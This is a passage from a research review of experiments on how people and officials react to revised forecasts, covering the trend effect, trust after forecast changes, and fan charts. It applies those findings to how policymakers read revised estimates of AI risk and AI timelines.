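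Even when people could compare all three cities, about two thirds expected Westerlea's risk to keep rising and about two thirds expected Brookland's to keep falling. On average, they expected the safest and most dangerous cities to be equally risky within two weeks.

### How close an event feels

In *Revising Probability Estimates* (2016), Sam Maglio and Evan Polman studied how near an event feels after a revision, rather than what people expect the next forecast to be. In one of their ten studies, described in Collins's *How Changing Predictions Affect Our Decision-Making*, they told each of 76 people on a university campus that scientists had first put the chance of climate change driving barn swallows to extinction by 2050 at 20%, 30% or 40%, and now put it at 30%. People who heard of an upward revision rated the extinction as feeling 36% closer than people who heard of a downward one,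 and 11% closer than people who heard of no change. Each group had only about 25 people, so the direction of these differences is more reliable than their size.

*What are the Odds?* (Vrablicz, 2021), a psychology thesis at the University of Vienna, describes a similar scenario about permanent damage to the saltiness of the oceans. The current estimate was again 30%, and people who had seen it rise from 20% were willing to pay more for an environmentally friendly product than people who had seen it fall from 40%. According to the thesis, Maglio and Polman found the effect on closeness with revisions as small as 5 points and as large as 30. The effect disappeared when they led participants to believe that the estimate would not be revised again. This is good evidence that people were reacting to where they thought the estimate was going, since an effect caused only by the contrast between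 the old and new numbers would have remained.

Two of the studies took place outside the laboratory. Maglio recalls in The Conversation that he and Polman spent a week in 2014 visiting sports bars in Madison, Wisconsin (Collins places the bars in Chicago). They told some people that the Chicago Blackhawks' chance of reaching the ice hockey final had risen from 10% to 20%, and others that it had fallen from 30% to 20%. Both histories were false. People who heard that the odds had risen expected a better result and predicted bigger bar tabs, but Maglio doesn't report what anyone spent.

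In an experiment reported in the University of Toronto's *What's the likelihood of THAT happening?*, shoppers at a farmers' market made a real choice between two free bottles of wine. The cheaper bottle had no risk of being spoiled, while the more expensive one had a 15% chance of it. Shoppers were more willing to take the more expensive bottle if its risk had fallen from 20% than if it had risen from 10%. Choosing wine is very different from regulating AI, but many policy choices also involve either accepting a risk to get something better or settling for less to avoid it.

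In *The rise and fall of scary numbers*, Erlandsson, Hohle and colleagues (2018) ran seven experiments with statistics about different kinds of cancer. Typically, the estimated risk of death was 22% in 2014 and had been 37%, 22% or 7% two years earlier. Participants rated cancers with rising figures as more severe than cancers with similar current figures, and gave more real money to projects to prevent them. The researchers add that the effect has limits.

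Some of the experiments used expert estimates of risk, and others used counts of yearly deaths. If deaths from one cancer have tripled in two years, something in the world is probably causing the rise and may continue to, which is a fair reason to spend more on fighting that cancer. But an expert who has tripled her estimate may only have corrected a mistake.

An earlier experiment is closer to a pure change of opinion, because it concerned a criminal suspect's guilt, which could not have changed between the two estimates. Juanchich, Teigen and Villejoubert told participants that a profiler had revised the probability that the suspect was guilty after considering new evidence. Hohle and Teigen later reanalysed the answers and found that participants were more convinced of the suspect's guilt when the profiler had raised his estimate to 60% than when he had lowered it to 60%. The same was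 true at 40%. The direction of the revision mattered at least as much as whether the final figure was 40% or 60%.

### A failed extension and a reversal

Vrablicz tried to extend Maglio and Polman's work but found no effect. In her preregistered study, 106 people, mostly Viennese students, imagined everyday events such as a camping trip that depended on good weather. They were told that the chance of sunshine was now 95%, either up from 90% or down from 100%. On a scale from 1 (very close) to 7 (very distant), participants rated the events 3.18 on average after an upward revision and 3.19 after a downward one. Given the spread of their answers, the study could have missed a true difference of up to about 0.4 points, so the result counts against a large effect but not a small one.

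She gives several possible reasons. An estimate of 95% has almost no room to rise, while the estimates in Maglio and Polman's experiments on closeness were all below 50%. Her participants also received the probability of sunshine but rated the closeness of the trip. She doubts that asking indirectly explains much, because in another of her studies answers to the same indirect question differed clearly between high- and low-probability events. Most published estimates of AI catastrophe are well below 50%, so they resemble Maglio and Polman's numbers more than hers. Still, she knew of no attempt to repeat their result other than her own.

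Hovem, Mannberg and Terum (2018), in *Do trends in forecasted avalanche danger affect our perception*, asked 63 people whose work exposes them to avalanches to consider two situations with a current danger level of 3. The level had risen from 2 in one situation and fallen from 4 in the other. On average, they saw more danger when it had fallen from 4, the opposite of what the trend effect would suggest. Giving them more information about the avalanche conditions made no difference.

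These people may have been averaging the two levels, and may also have known that snow that was very unstable yesterday can stay dangerous after the official level drops. Neither explanation contradicts Hohle and Teigen's results outright, because someone can think a slope is more dangerous now and still expect tomorrow's level to be lower. But the avalanche workers were judging a risk they knew, whereas the landslide students were guessing how strangers would feel. Officials who have followed AI forecasts for years might, like the avalanche workers, keep worrying about a risk when forecasters have just lowered their estimate of it.

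### Whether the readers are making a mistake

Expecting another revision would be sensible if the participants thought that forecasters under-react. Hohle and Teigen tested this by including a computer model, reasoning that a machine has no pride or stubbornness to slow it down. About 68% of people expected the computer's forecasts to keep moving in the same direction, and 73% expected this of the scientist's, a difference small enough to be chance. In *When probabilities change*, Hohle and Teigen (2018) also found that people projected the trend when the two forecasts came from different experts, even though the second expert had no earlier estimate to defend.

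Neither test is conclusive, because participants could have had another reason to expect further revisions in the same direction. They read, about both the scientist and the computer, that forecasts might change because of improved models "or changes in the factors affecting the climate". They could have taken the second possibility to mean that the climate had got worse since 2000 and would keep getting worse, in which case any competent forecaster, human or machine, would revise the same way again. Hohle and Teigen themselves suggest that people confuse a change in a prediction with a change in the thing predicted.

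The confusion matters most when an estimate has a fixed deadline. A scientist's estimate of the chance of 3 °C of warming by 2100 should already account for all the warming she expects by then. If emissions rise next year as she predicted, she has no reason to change it. Similarly, a forecaster's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 should already account for the progress he expects AI to make. An official who mentally raises that estimate because AI systems keep improving is counting that progress twice. But the risk of an earthquake over the next few weeks can rise from one fortnight to the next because the ground has changed, so projecting a further rise is less obviously wrong.

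The form of the questions may have encouraged people to expect a change. People usually assume that a fact is mentioned because it is relevant, so participants who read about the 60% from 2000 probably felt they should use it. Asking them to imagine a new report ten years later also suggests that it will contain something new. Hohle and Teigen reply that this can't explain why people used the old figure as they did, when they could have averaged the two or taken the disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. A better answer to the objection is the result for the city of Pryedge, whose estimate had stayed at 40%. When participants guessed its next estimate, 81% of those who saw all the cities said 40% again, as did 59% of those who saw Pryedge alone. The request for a new forecast was therefore not enough to make most people predict a change.

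Careful thought doesn't seem to remove the habit either. In their 2018 experiments, Hohle and Teigen had participants consider reasons for the revision before guessing, and the trend effect persisted. Giving officials more time may therefore not be enough to prevent it. But the reasons in this experiment didn't come from a forecaster who had ruled out further movement. If a briefing explained that an estimate rose only because the survey team corrected an error, readers might well stop expecting it to keep rising.

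People also expect a run of success to continue when they know the results are random. In *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, about 8,000 participants predicted coin tosses, and those who had guessed well so far tended to expect to keep guessing well. They had no good reason to expect this, whereas a trend in climate estimates might continue because the forecaster updates slowly or the climate is getting worse. The participants were judging their own luck rather than an expert's estimate, so the study is only indirect evidence that the trend effect comes from a general habit of extending patterns.

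### Two figures or a longer record

The trend effect disappeared when Hohle and Teigen added an earlier estimate, so that the forecast no longer moved in only one direction. People who saw a forecast go from 60% to 70% expected it to rise further, but people who saw it go from 70% to 60% and back to 70% did not, even though the latest estimate and the latest revision were the same. The added estimate showed readers that the forecast could go down as well as up.

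A briefing that gives only two figures from a series can mislead even if both are correct. Suppose that a source put the chance of some AI catastrophe at 20% in 2024, 10% in 2025 and 15% in 2026. An adviser could write "15%, up from 10% last year" or "15%, down from 20% two years ago". The experiments suggest that a minister who read the first wording would expect the risk to rise, and one who read the second would expect it to fall. An adviser who wanted money for AI safety could pick the first, and one who wanted to delay regulation could pick the second. According to the University of Toronto, Maglio advises marketers to make a similar choice, stressing an upward trend if they have one and otherwise giving only the latest estimate or assuring customers that the decline means nothing. Giving ministers all three figures would make this kind of selection harder.

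A longer record of estimates is less likely to weaken people's expectation of further movement when every revision has gone the same way. Someone who sees 5%, 10% and 15% has more of a pattern to extend than someone who sees only 10% and 15%. Carlson and Shu, whose work on streaks Hohle and Teigen discuss, found that three similar results in a row are enough to make people feel that more will follow. Several AI forecasts have moved in one direction for a few editions at a time. A chart of such a run could strengthen the expectation, while a chart of estimates that rose and fell would weaken it.

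Readers may also respond differently depending on whether they see the whole record at once or one number at a time. *Adaptive Anchoring Model* reports experiments in which people predicted how series of measured values, such as salaries, would continue. When a steady trend was presented step by step, people relied more on the most recent values and followed the trend more fully, which made their predictions more accurate because the trend was real. Officials usually see AI forecasts step by step, as each edition comes out. If they respond to forecasts as these people did to salaries, they will give the last few revisions a lot of weight, which would make their predictions worse when the forecast already includes all the available evidence.

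Showing an old figure can also affect how people judge a forecaster once the outcome is known. In Hohle and Teigen (2018), participants considered an event that happened after a forecaster had lowered its probability from 50% to 40%. They judged this forecast less accurate than a single forecast of 40%, understandably, since the forecaster had moved away from what turned out to be the truth. But the revised forecast does better on squared error, a standard scoring rule under which lower scores are better. The 50% estimate scores 0.25 and the 40% estimate scores 0.36, so if each stood for half the time, the forecaster who revised averages about 0.31, compared with 0.36 for the single forecast.

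People also judged two forecasters with different estimates to be more in agreement if both had revised in the same direction. If one AI specialist goes from 5% to 10% and another from 40% to 45%, a policymaker may think the experts are converging, although they are still 35 points apart.

These experiments give less evidence on whether officials would be better off seeing only the latest number. The first three studies compare people who saw an upward revision with people who saw a downward one. The barn swallow and cancer experiments add people who saw the same figure twice, but a repeated figure also shows that the forecaster looked again and didn't change her mind. Only the comparison of accuracy judgements clearly sets a revised forecast against a single one. We therefore don't know whether people who see just "70%" would expect the next estimate to be 70%, or would guess a direction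 from what they already believe about the subject.

Maglio and Polman found that the effect vanished when people expected no more revisions. Few AI forecasters could honestly promise to stop revising, but they could say something weaker, such as "We expect to change this estimate again, and our evidence gives us no reason to think the average change will be upward". Officials would then know what the forecaster expects, instead of having to guess it from the last two numbers.

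## Experiments on trust in forecasters who change their numbers

A forecaster who tells officials to expect further revisions may worry that each one will reduce their trust in her. Weather forecasters have the same worry, because their models keep producing new predictions until a storm arrives. NOAA, the American weather agency, recommends consistency between forecasts, and some forecasters hold back changes for fear of confusing the public. In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) tested whether changing a forecast does reduce trust. They distinguished inconsistency, a difference between two successive forecasts of the same event, from inaccuracy, a difference between the latest forecast and the outcome.

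### Snow forecasts and school closures

In the experiments, students at the University of Washington advised schools on whether to close because of snow. Students were supposed to recommend closing if they expected six inches or more. In each round, they saw a Monday forecast of Wednesday's snowfall, then a Tuesday forecast for the same day. They then made their recommendation and learned how much snow had fallen.

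Each student in the experiment started with 120 points and lost 2 each time she closed the school. If she kept it open and at least six inches of snow fell, she lost 6. After 24 rounds, she earned a dollar for every 4 points above 72. A student who closed the school every time would end with exactly 72 points and earn nothing, so students had a financial reason to read the forecasts.

The students rated their trust from 1 to 6 after each forecast and again after the outcome. Burgeno and Joslyn chose the numbers so that, in the rounds they analysed, half of the Tuesday forecasts repeated Monday's forecast and half changed it. Half of each kind came true. In one round, the forecast rose from 4 inches to 6, and 6 inches fell.

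In Experiment 1, average trust after the outcome was 3.21 when the forecast had stayed the same and 3.07 when it had changed. Average trust was 3.35 when the Tuesday forecast was right and 2.93 when it was wrong, a difference three times as large. The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, a standard measure where 0.2 is usually called small and 0.8 large. The figures for Experiments 2 and 3 come from *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust* (Burgeno, 2022), a dissertation that reprints the study.

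| Experiment | Students | Trust lost to a change, before the outcome (d) | Trust lost to a change, after the outcome (d) | Trust lost to an error (d) | Average trust: changed and right | Average trust: unchanged and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 363 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 3.25 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 162 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 3.29 | 3.10 |
| 3 | 158 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 3.21 | 3.11 |

Errors reduced trust more than changes did in all three experiments, but the gap was much smaller in Experiment 3. The earlier experiments may have understated the harm from changes, because every error crossed the six-inch threshold and led a student who followed the forecast to the wrong decision, while only half of the changes crossed it. In Experiment 3, every change crossed the threshold, so the Monday and Tuesday forecasts supported opposite decisions about whether to close the school.

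Policymakers may react in a similar way. If an estimate of AI risk goes from 10% to 12%, most plans can stay as they are, and policymakers will probably lose little trust in the forecaster. They could lose much more if a revision reverses the case for a law or a budget.

When new evidence contradicts a forecaster's published number, she can change it and be right or keep it and be wrong. The last two columns of the table compare these cases. In Experiments 1 and 2, students trusted her more when she changed the number. In Experiment 3 the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance, so updating neither clearly raised nor clearly lowered their trust.

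Burgeno and Joslyn use a storm that threatened western Washington State in October 2016 to illustrate the choice between revising a forecast and keeping it consistent. On a Wednesday, forecasters warned of historic and destructive winds for Saturday. By late Friday the chance of an extreme storm was clearly shrinking, but they didn't immediately downgrade the public forecast. The storm weakened and moved further out to sea, and critics around the country called the forecast a gross exaggeration. The forecasters had stayed consistent to protect trust, but they probably lost some of it. We can't know how people would have reacted to a downgrade on Friday, and some might have complained about that too.

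### What readers took from a changed forecast

When students estimated Wednesday's snowfall themselves, Tuesday's forecast influenced them at least six times as much as Monday's. They treated Tuesday's forecast as a replacement for Monday's, which makes sense for weather because later forecasts are usually more accurate.

The students also rarely extended the trend. In Burgeno's analysis of Experiment 1, only 10% of estimates went above the Tuesday forecast after an upward change, and 12% went below it after a downward one. Most of Hohle and Teigen's participants, however, expected a revised forecast to keep moving. The difference in questions may matter here, since Hohle and Teigen asked what the forecaster would say next, while Burgeno and Joslyn asked what would happen. A policymaker could expect an AI forecaster's next estimate to be higher and still use the current one for planning.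 The snow forecasts also came with a one-day deadline and a small cash prize, which may have encouraged students to think about snow rather than the forecaster.

A changed forecast made students slightly less certain. In Experiment 1, the range of snowfall that wouldn't surprise them was 3.5 inches wide after a changed forecast and 3.35 inches after an unchanged one. The added uncertainty is reasonable if changes are a sign that the weather is hard to predict.

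Changes in the forecast also affected students' decisions. When the Tuesday forecast in Experiment 2 was 4 inches, students closed the school 23% of the time if Monday's forecast had been different and 9% if it had been the same. Burgeno and Joslyn see this as caution in the face of uncertainty. A simpler explanation is that some of the Monday forecasts had been for 6 inches and a few students still gave them weight. When the Tuesday forecast was 7 inches, students closed the school slightly less often after a change (91% against 95%), which fits the simpler explanation better.

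The researchers expected distrust to build up. They attributed the forecasts to four invented companies, each of which either always changed its forecast or never did. But students who saw six changes in a row from one company generally trusted it no less at the end than at the beginning. The students seem to have judged each forecast separately. Officials who follow a few well-known AI forecasters for years have more reason to form an opinion of each forecaster.

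These experiments tested changes in forecasts, not changes in advice. Burgeno and Joslyn suspect that people tolerate changes in advice less well, and cite a study in which conflicting evacuation orders before Hurricane Katrina contributed to some residents' decisions to stay. Many AI forecasters also recommend policies. If one of them publishes a report that adds three years to her median date and withdraws her call for emergency legislation, the experiments apply only to how readers react to the new date.

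### Adding probabilities to a revised forecast

In a later experiment, Burgeno and Joslyn tested whether stating a probability would protect trust when a forecast changes (*The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust*, 2023). They used the school task again, with 130 rounds based on real forecasts of a snowstorm in the eastern United States in February 2017. About half of the 398 students whose answers they analysed saw only a number of inches. The rest also saw the chance of six inches or more, as in "4 inches of snow, with a 30% chance of 6 or more".

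Students who saw the probabilities trusted the forecasts slightly more, averaging 3.99 on the six-point scale, compared with 3.82 for those who didn't. Errors also lowered their trust a little less. Each extra inch of error raised the odds of a lower trust rating by 13% with the probabilities and 17% without them.

Trust rose with the size of the change, which surprised the researchers. Each extra inch of difference between Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts reduced the odds of a lower trust rating by about 4% when the forecasts didn't include probabilities and by about 10% when they did. Because trust didn't fall, the experiment couldn't show whether probabilities prevent a loss of trust after a change.

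The particular storm may explain this. Most of the changes were upward, and in 72% of those rounds even more snow fell than the Tuesday forecast predicted. Students who expected the increase to continue would have felt that the forecasts were moving in the right direction. Only 31% of the changes crossed the six-inch threshold, compared with at least half in the earlier experiments. Burgeno and Joslyn also suggest that a change gives a rough warning of uncertainty, so the forecast seems less wrong when it misses. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The 2020 experiments balanced upward and downward changes, so they are better evidence about the effect of revision itself.

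Probabilities more clearly improved decisions. Students lost 2 points for closing a school and 6 for wrongly keeping it open, so closing was worthwhile whenever the chance of six inches was above 2/6, or 33%. Students who saw the probabilities closed more often above that point and less often below it. Large changes in the forecast made students close more often whether or not it was worthwhile. An official who sees an AI forecast keep changing might likewise become more cautious, but he can't tell from the changes alone when caution is worthwhile.

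The researchers made the probabilities in this experiment reliable by adjusting some of them, so that events given a 30% chance, for example, happened about 30% of the time. In Experiment 1 of the earlier study, some students saw probabilities between 30% and 60%, but six inches fell half the time regardless of the stated probability. Those probabilities didn't increase trust, and Burgeno thinks this was probably because they were unreliable. Nobody can yet check whether AI catastrophes that forecasters rate at 10% happen 10% of the time, so giving a percentage may improve an AI forecaster's reputation less than a meteorologist's.

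### Ranges that narrow or widen

Forecasters who publish ranges can revise their confidence as well as their central estimate. In *Trusting an uncertain forecaster*, Løhre, Teigen and Hohle ran two experiments on how people judge such revisions. Participants read about a fictional climate scientist who gave one range in 2001 and another in 2014 for a quantity such as the warming expected by 2100.

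In the first experiment, people trusted the scientist more when her range had narrowed than when it had widened. They were also more inclined to say that scientists were getting better at predicting climate change when it had narrowed. Her latest range was the same in both cases, and only the earlier one differed. People expected a range that had narrowed to narrow further in her next report, much as they expect a revised estimate to keep moving.

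In the second experiment, the scientist changed only one end of her range. People still saw narrowing as a sign of improvement, but it no longer raised their trust overall. Trust fell when she widened the range by lowering the bottom end, but not when she raised the top. Løhre and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a higher top end for sea-level rise sounds like a warning of greater danger rather than an admission of doubt. The difference in trust between the two ends fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.061), so the experiment needs repeating.

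For AI timelines, the early end of the range is the alarming one. If readers react as they did to sea level estimates, a forecaster who widens "2030 to 2045" to "2028 to 2045" may keep readers' trust, while one who widens it to "2030 to 2060" may lose some, even though both may be right to be less certain.

A preference for ranges that narrow over time gives forecasters a reason to start with a wider range than they believe and tighten it later, or to refuse to widen a range when new evidence conflicts with the old. An honest forecaster's range for AI timelines need not narrow as the years pass, so a policymaker who treats narrowing as a sign of skill will sometimes reward overconfidence.

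### How people read charts of uncertainty

Central banks have to publish forecasts repeatedly, and they regularly miss. The Bank of England has long presented its inflation forecasts as fan charts, which show a central forecast with shaded bands for other possible outcomes. In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting and recommended dropping the fan charts because he thought they added little to what the Bank could say more directly. *Anchors aweigh?* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026), a Bank of England staff paper, tested what readers would lose without them.

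Part I compared formats, using 300 members of the British public and 75 experts, who included economics doctoral students, central bank staff, market participants and financial journalists. Each person saw five invented inflation forecasts in different formats and earned extra money for correct answers. The formats were:

- a point forecast, which is a single line with no sign of uncertainty;
- a fan chart with bands for 70% and 90% of outcomes;
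- a plain range covering 99% of outcomes;
- a box-and-whisker plot, with a box for the middle 50% of outcomes and lines extending to 99%;
- a "speedometer", with a needle on the most likely value and probabilities printed around the dial;
- a dot plot, in which each of nine dots is one forecaster's most likely value.

People found the point forecast easiest. The public rated it 4.9 out of 7 for ease and the fan chart 4.1, while the experts rated them 6.2 and 5.8. In every format, including when the chart showed uncertainty, about 80% of the public and more than 95% of the experts correctly identified the most likely value.

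The formats differed much more in what people learned about other outcomes. When asked how likely inflation was to fall within certain limits, about 50% of the public answered correctly from the fan chart, 42% from the speedometer and the box-and-whisker plot, and 17% from the plain range. The researchers marked the plain range strictly, classing another answer to it as understandable but not correct. Among experts, 80% answered correctly from the fan chart.

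The speedometer scored slightly higher than the fan chart on overall accuracy among the public, but both groups found the speedometer the hardest format to understand, with scores of 3.3 and 3.4 for ease. The researchers therefore prefer the fan chart, which did well on both accuracy and ease.

A point forecast doesn't show how uncertain it is, and half of the public correctly replied that they couldn't tell. The other half thought there was little uncertainty. The dots in a dot plot show how far forecasters disagree about the most likely value, so nine forecasters who all choose 3% may each think that 1% or 5% is quite possible. Yet many people, including some of the experts, read the dots as showing low uncertainty. More than three quarters of the public were willing to read a specific probability from a point forecast or a dot plot, although neither contains one.

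Charts of AI timelines that show only each forecaster's median date can lead readers to the same mistake. If five specialists give median dates between 2029 and 2032, an official may conclude that the milestone will almost certainly arrive by 2032, even though each specialist may see a 40% chance that it won't.

### A forecast, a miss and a revised forecast

Part II followed people's expectations through a whole cycle of forecasting. McMahon and colleagues describe it as having 1,600 participants, but their tables contain 1,598 sets of answers from about 800 people, who each went through the cycle twice. They saw a point forecast in one round and a fan chart in the other, in random order. Each round had four stages:

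1. Participants saw 12 years of invented inflation figures, with the central bank's past forecasts, and made their own forecasts for the next three years (Years 0, 1 and 2).
2. They saw the bank's forecast for those years and could change their own.
3. They learned the actual inflation rate for Year 0, which differed from the bank's forecast by a random amount, and could revise their forecasts for Years 1 and 2.
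4. They saw the bank's revised forecast, in the same format as before, and made their final changes.

The researchers measured how far each person's forecast was from the bank's, which was also the best possible forecast, and called a small gap "anchoring". At the start, 65% of forecasts for Year 2 were within half a percentage point of the bank's. After people saw the bank's forecast, the share rose to 90%. When the bank's forecast missed, the share fell back to 65%, so the bank had lost the influence it gained. Its revised forecast restored most of that influence, raising the share to 84%.

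Some misses were worse than others. Suppose inflation is 3% and the bank expects it to reach 2% by Year 2. If the next figure is 2.5%, the bank has missed its short-term forecast, but inflation is moving toward 2%. If the figure is 4%, the Year 2 forecast looks doubtful as well. McMahon and colleagues call the second kind of miss "unlucky".

The table shows how much further people were from the best forecast after seeing a fan chart than after seeing a point forecast, in hundredths of a percentage point. Negative numbers mean people were closer after seeing the fan chart. An asterisk marks differences statistically significant at the 5% level.

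| Moment | Both rounds | First round only |
|---|---|---|
| After the bank's first forecast | +3.1* | +5.1* |
| After a miss of any kind | −1.2 | +2.1 |
| After an unlucky miss | −4.9* | −0.3 |
| After a large unlucky miss | −12.0* | −5.6 |
| After a large unlucky miss with inflation too high | −25.3* | −15.1* |
| After the bank's revised forecast | +1.1 | +3.7 |

At first, the point forecast brought people's forecasts slightly closer to the bank's than the fan chart did, but the fan chart did much better after the worst misses. A large, unlucky miss with inflation too high pushed people who had seen a point forecast about 0.29 points further from the best forecast, and had almost no effect on those who had seen a fan chart. McMahon and colleagues compare the fan chart to an insurance policy, which costs a little every time and pays out after a disaster.

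The comparison is fair, but the fan chart looks less protective in the first round alone, when nobody had yet seen the other format and one chart could not influence how people read the next. In that round, the fan chart prevented about half of the damage from the worst misses, and its effect on other misses could be chance. The paper treats these results as confirmation, but they confirm the effect only for the worst misses.

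McMahon and colleagues also argue that the fan chart's benefit probably outweighs its initial disadvantage, even if bad misses are rare. Their averages don't quite support this. Across all misses, the fan chart's average advantage was 1.2 hundredths of a point, which could be chance and is smaller than its initial disadvantage of 3.1 hundredths. After the revised forecast, the format made no clear difference. The argument works only if a very bad miss does harm out of proportion to its size, for instance by making people stop listening to the forecaster. That may well be true, but the experiment couldn't test whether people would stop listening, because its paid participants had to continue.

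Fan charts also made people a little more realistic about uncertainty. The researchers asked for a lower and an upper limit that would "almost certainly include the true value". Most people were badly overconfident, giving ranges narrower than the band that had held the middle half of past inflation figures. The payment scheme rewarded narrower ranges, which probably contributed. Just after the bank's first forecast, fan charts with a 90% band widened people's ranges by about 10% of the width of that middle band, while those with a 70% band had no clear effect. After a miss, both kinds protected anchoring about equally well.

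A range is the better choice for a forecaster who publishes every quarter and will eventually miss badly, and it also gives readers a more accurate idea of what could happen. A point forecast has a slight advantage if the forecaster publishes only once and wants people to adopt the forecast. The experiment compared the formats over only one revision. Because everyone saw the bank's past record, it also can't show whether people would have done better or worse without the old forecasts.

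### When the outcome is years away

Students in the snow experiments learned within about a minute whether a forecast was right, as did participants in the inflation experiment. Nobody can yet check most AI forecasts against outcomes, so people can see the revisions but usually not the errors, which were the largest source of lost trust in these experiments.

The closest comparison is with the ratings that students gave before they knew how much snow had fallen. A changed forecast reduced trust less at that point (effects between 0.17 and 0.39) than it did afterwards. Burgeno and Joslyn had expected the opposite, because other research suggests that people take consistency as a sign of skill and should rely on it most when they have no other evidence. The effect may have grown partly because two different forecasts can't both be right. When Tuesday's forecast came true, Monday's had been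 wrong, and that error may have lowered the students' trust.

But these students had seen earlier forecasts succeed or fail, so even before an outcome they had other evidence of how good the forecasts were. A policymaker who reads AI forecasts has much less of this evidence, and may judge a forecaster mainly by how often and how much she revises her estimates. Revisions could then affect trust more than they did for snow forecasts. Burgeno and Joslyn call for tests in other fields and over longer periods.

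A forecast of when something will happen can look wrong long before the outcome is known, for example when the forecaster's most likely year passes without the event. The inflation results suggest that showing the spread of possible dates in advance would help most in these cases, although nobody has tested this with AI timelines.

Keeping readers' expectations close to a forecast helps only if the forecast is good. McMahon and colleagues' invented central bank always made the best possible forecast, and its 90% bands contained 90% of simulated outcomes. AI forecasters set their bands partly by judgement, and nobody knows whether those bands are too narrow. A policymaker who sticks with an AI forecast after a surprise may be sensibly allowing for bad luck or ignoring the first sign that the forecaster's model is wrong.

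Burgeno and Joslyn measured trust in the quality of a forecast, which they distinguish from trust in the forecaster's intentions. In AI, intentions are often in dispute, since some forecasters work for AI companies and others campaign for regulation. If a company's forecaster moves her predicted date later just before a vote on a safety bill, people may ask whom the change helps before they ask whether it is accurate. The students in the experiment had no reason to question the forecasters' motives, because the invented weather companies gained nothing from snow.

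## Studies of how officials take in new estimates

Few participants in the experiments on revised forecasts were officials, apart from the central bank staff among McMahon and colleagues' experts. Four other studies tested officials, though on different tasks. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) measured how well national security officials judge probabilities. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) and *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) examined how officials change their minds when they read research on public programmes. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether politicians misread evidence that conflicts with their views.

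| Study | Who took part | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman | 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, 73% of them serving military, on courses at four defence colleges | Gave the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements about world affairs was true |
| Vivalt and Coville | 400 people, mostly at development banks' workshops and headquarters; about 84 were policymakers, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers | Estimated a programme's effect, saw two invented study results, then estimated again |
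| Hjort and colleagues, first experiment | 764 Brazilian municipal officials, almost half of them mayors | Estimated a programme's effect before and after learning the results of real studies, one at a time |
| Hjort and colleagues, second experiment | 1,818 Brazilian mayors | About half received an invitation to a talk on research about tax collection |
| Baekgaard and colleagues | 954 Danish city councillors | Read tables of results and said which of two service providers did better |

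None of these studies used AI forecasts or showed officials several forecasts of the same event from one source. A search found no experiments that gave officials or legislative staff a series of revised forecasts. Any prediction about how officials would read a revised AI estimate is therefore an inference from studies of other tasks.

### Officials compared with other people

Three of the studies gave ordinary people the same task, and the officials did no better. When Friedman's officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. He had earlier given one of the surveys to 775 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and they were about as overconfident. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, did much better. Events they gave a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time, compared with 62% for the officials,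 though the officials had to answer from memory in one sitting.

Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in bias between policymakers, aid staff, researchers and Mechanical Turk workers, but they had only about 84 policymakers and could have missed a moderate difference. Baekgaard and colleagues repeated their own experiments with 1,006 Danish citizens. Political attitudes distorted the citizens' answers about as much as the councillors'.

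The policymakers differed more in their initial beliefs. They had higher expectations of development programmes than researchers did and were more certain of them, although they said they knew less about the programmes. An official may therefore read a revised AI estimate much as a student would, but compare it with a firmer opinion of their own. It is reasonable to expect the trend effect in officials too, since they share other biases, but nobody has tested them for it.

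### How far officials move towards new evidence

In the first Brazilian experiment, officials guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. They then learned what a real study elsewhere had found, along with its location and sample size, and guessed again. On average, they gave the study a weight of about 0.37, where 0 means keeping the old belief and 1 means adopting the study's result.

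The average combines very different reactions. About 28% of the officials didn't move, 43% moved part of the way to the study's result, 13% went past it, and 15% moved away from it. Officials could only answer in steps of 0.1 standard deviations, so rounding probably explains some of the odd answers. Vivalt and Coville used a finer scale, but only 55% of their participants' weights fell between 0 and 1.

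They suggest that a person surprised by a new result may decide that the programme's effect has changed over time, expect it to keep changing, and so overshoot. That would be a version of the trend effect, but they offer it only as a possibility.

Many officials in the Brazilian experiment saw a second study, which is the closest any of this research comes to showing them a sequence of estimates. They gave it a weight of 0.26, about 30% less than they gave the first. This makes sense for separate studies, because someone who has learned from one already knows more, so the next should change their mind less.

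The same habit would be a mistake with a revised forecast, because a competent forecaster's new number replaces her old one. Suppose an official relies entirely on one source for the probability of some AI catastrophe, and the source raises its estimate from 10% to 20%. If he treats the second figure like a second study and gives it a weight of 0.26, he will believe about 13%. This suggests that some officials could adjust too little to a revised AI estimate, while others, under the trend effect, could adjust too much. Students reading snow forecasts mostly treated the later forecast as a replacement, so describing the new figure as a replacement in a briefing may be enough to help officials do the same.

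### Good news and bad news

Vivalt and Coville tested whether people change their estimates more in response to good news. Participants estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment, then saw two results, one of them 2 percentage points above or below their estimate. When that result was higher, participants had about twice the odds of moving more than halfway towards the new evidence.

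The size of this effect depends on which participants the researchers included. Good news raised the average weight by 0.17 when they kept everyone with a weight between −0.5 and 1.5. When they kept only people with weights between 0 and 1, the difference fell to 0.08 and could have been due to chance.

The evidence that officials favour good news is suggestive at best. Hjort and colleagues found no such preference among Brazilian officials, who gave results above their own guess an extra weight of 0.02 (standard error 0.07). But the two large studies in that experiment had found smaller effects, so bad news tended to come with stronger evidence, which could have hidden a preference for good news. Analysing large and small studies separately removes this problem, but the estimates (0.12 and 0.10) are too imprecise to rule out an asymmetry as big as the one Vivalt and Coville found.

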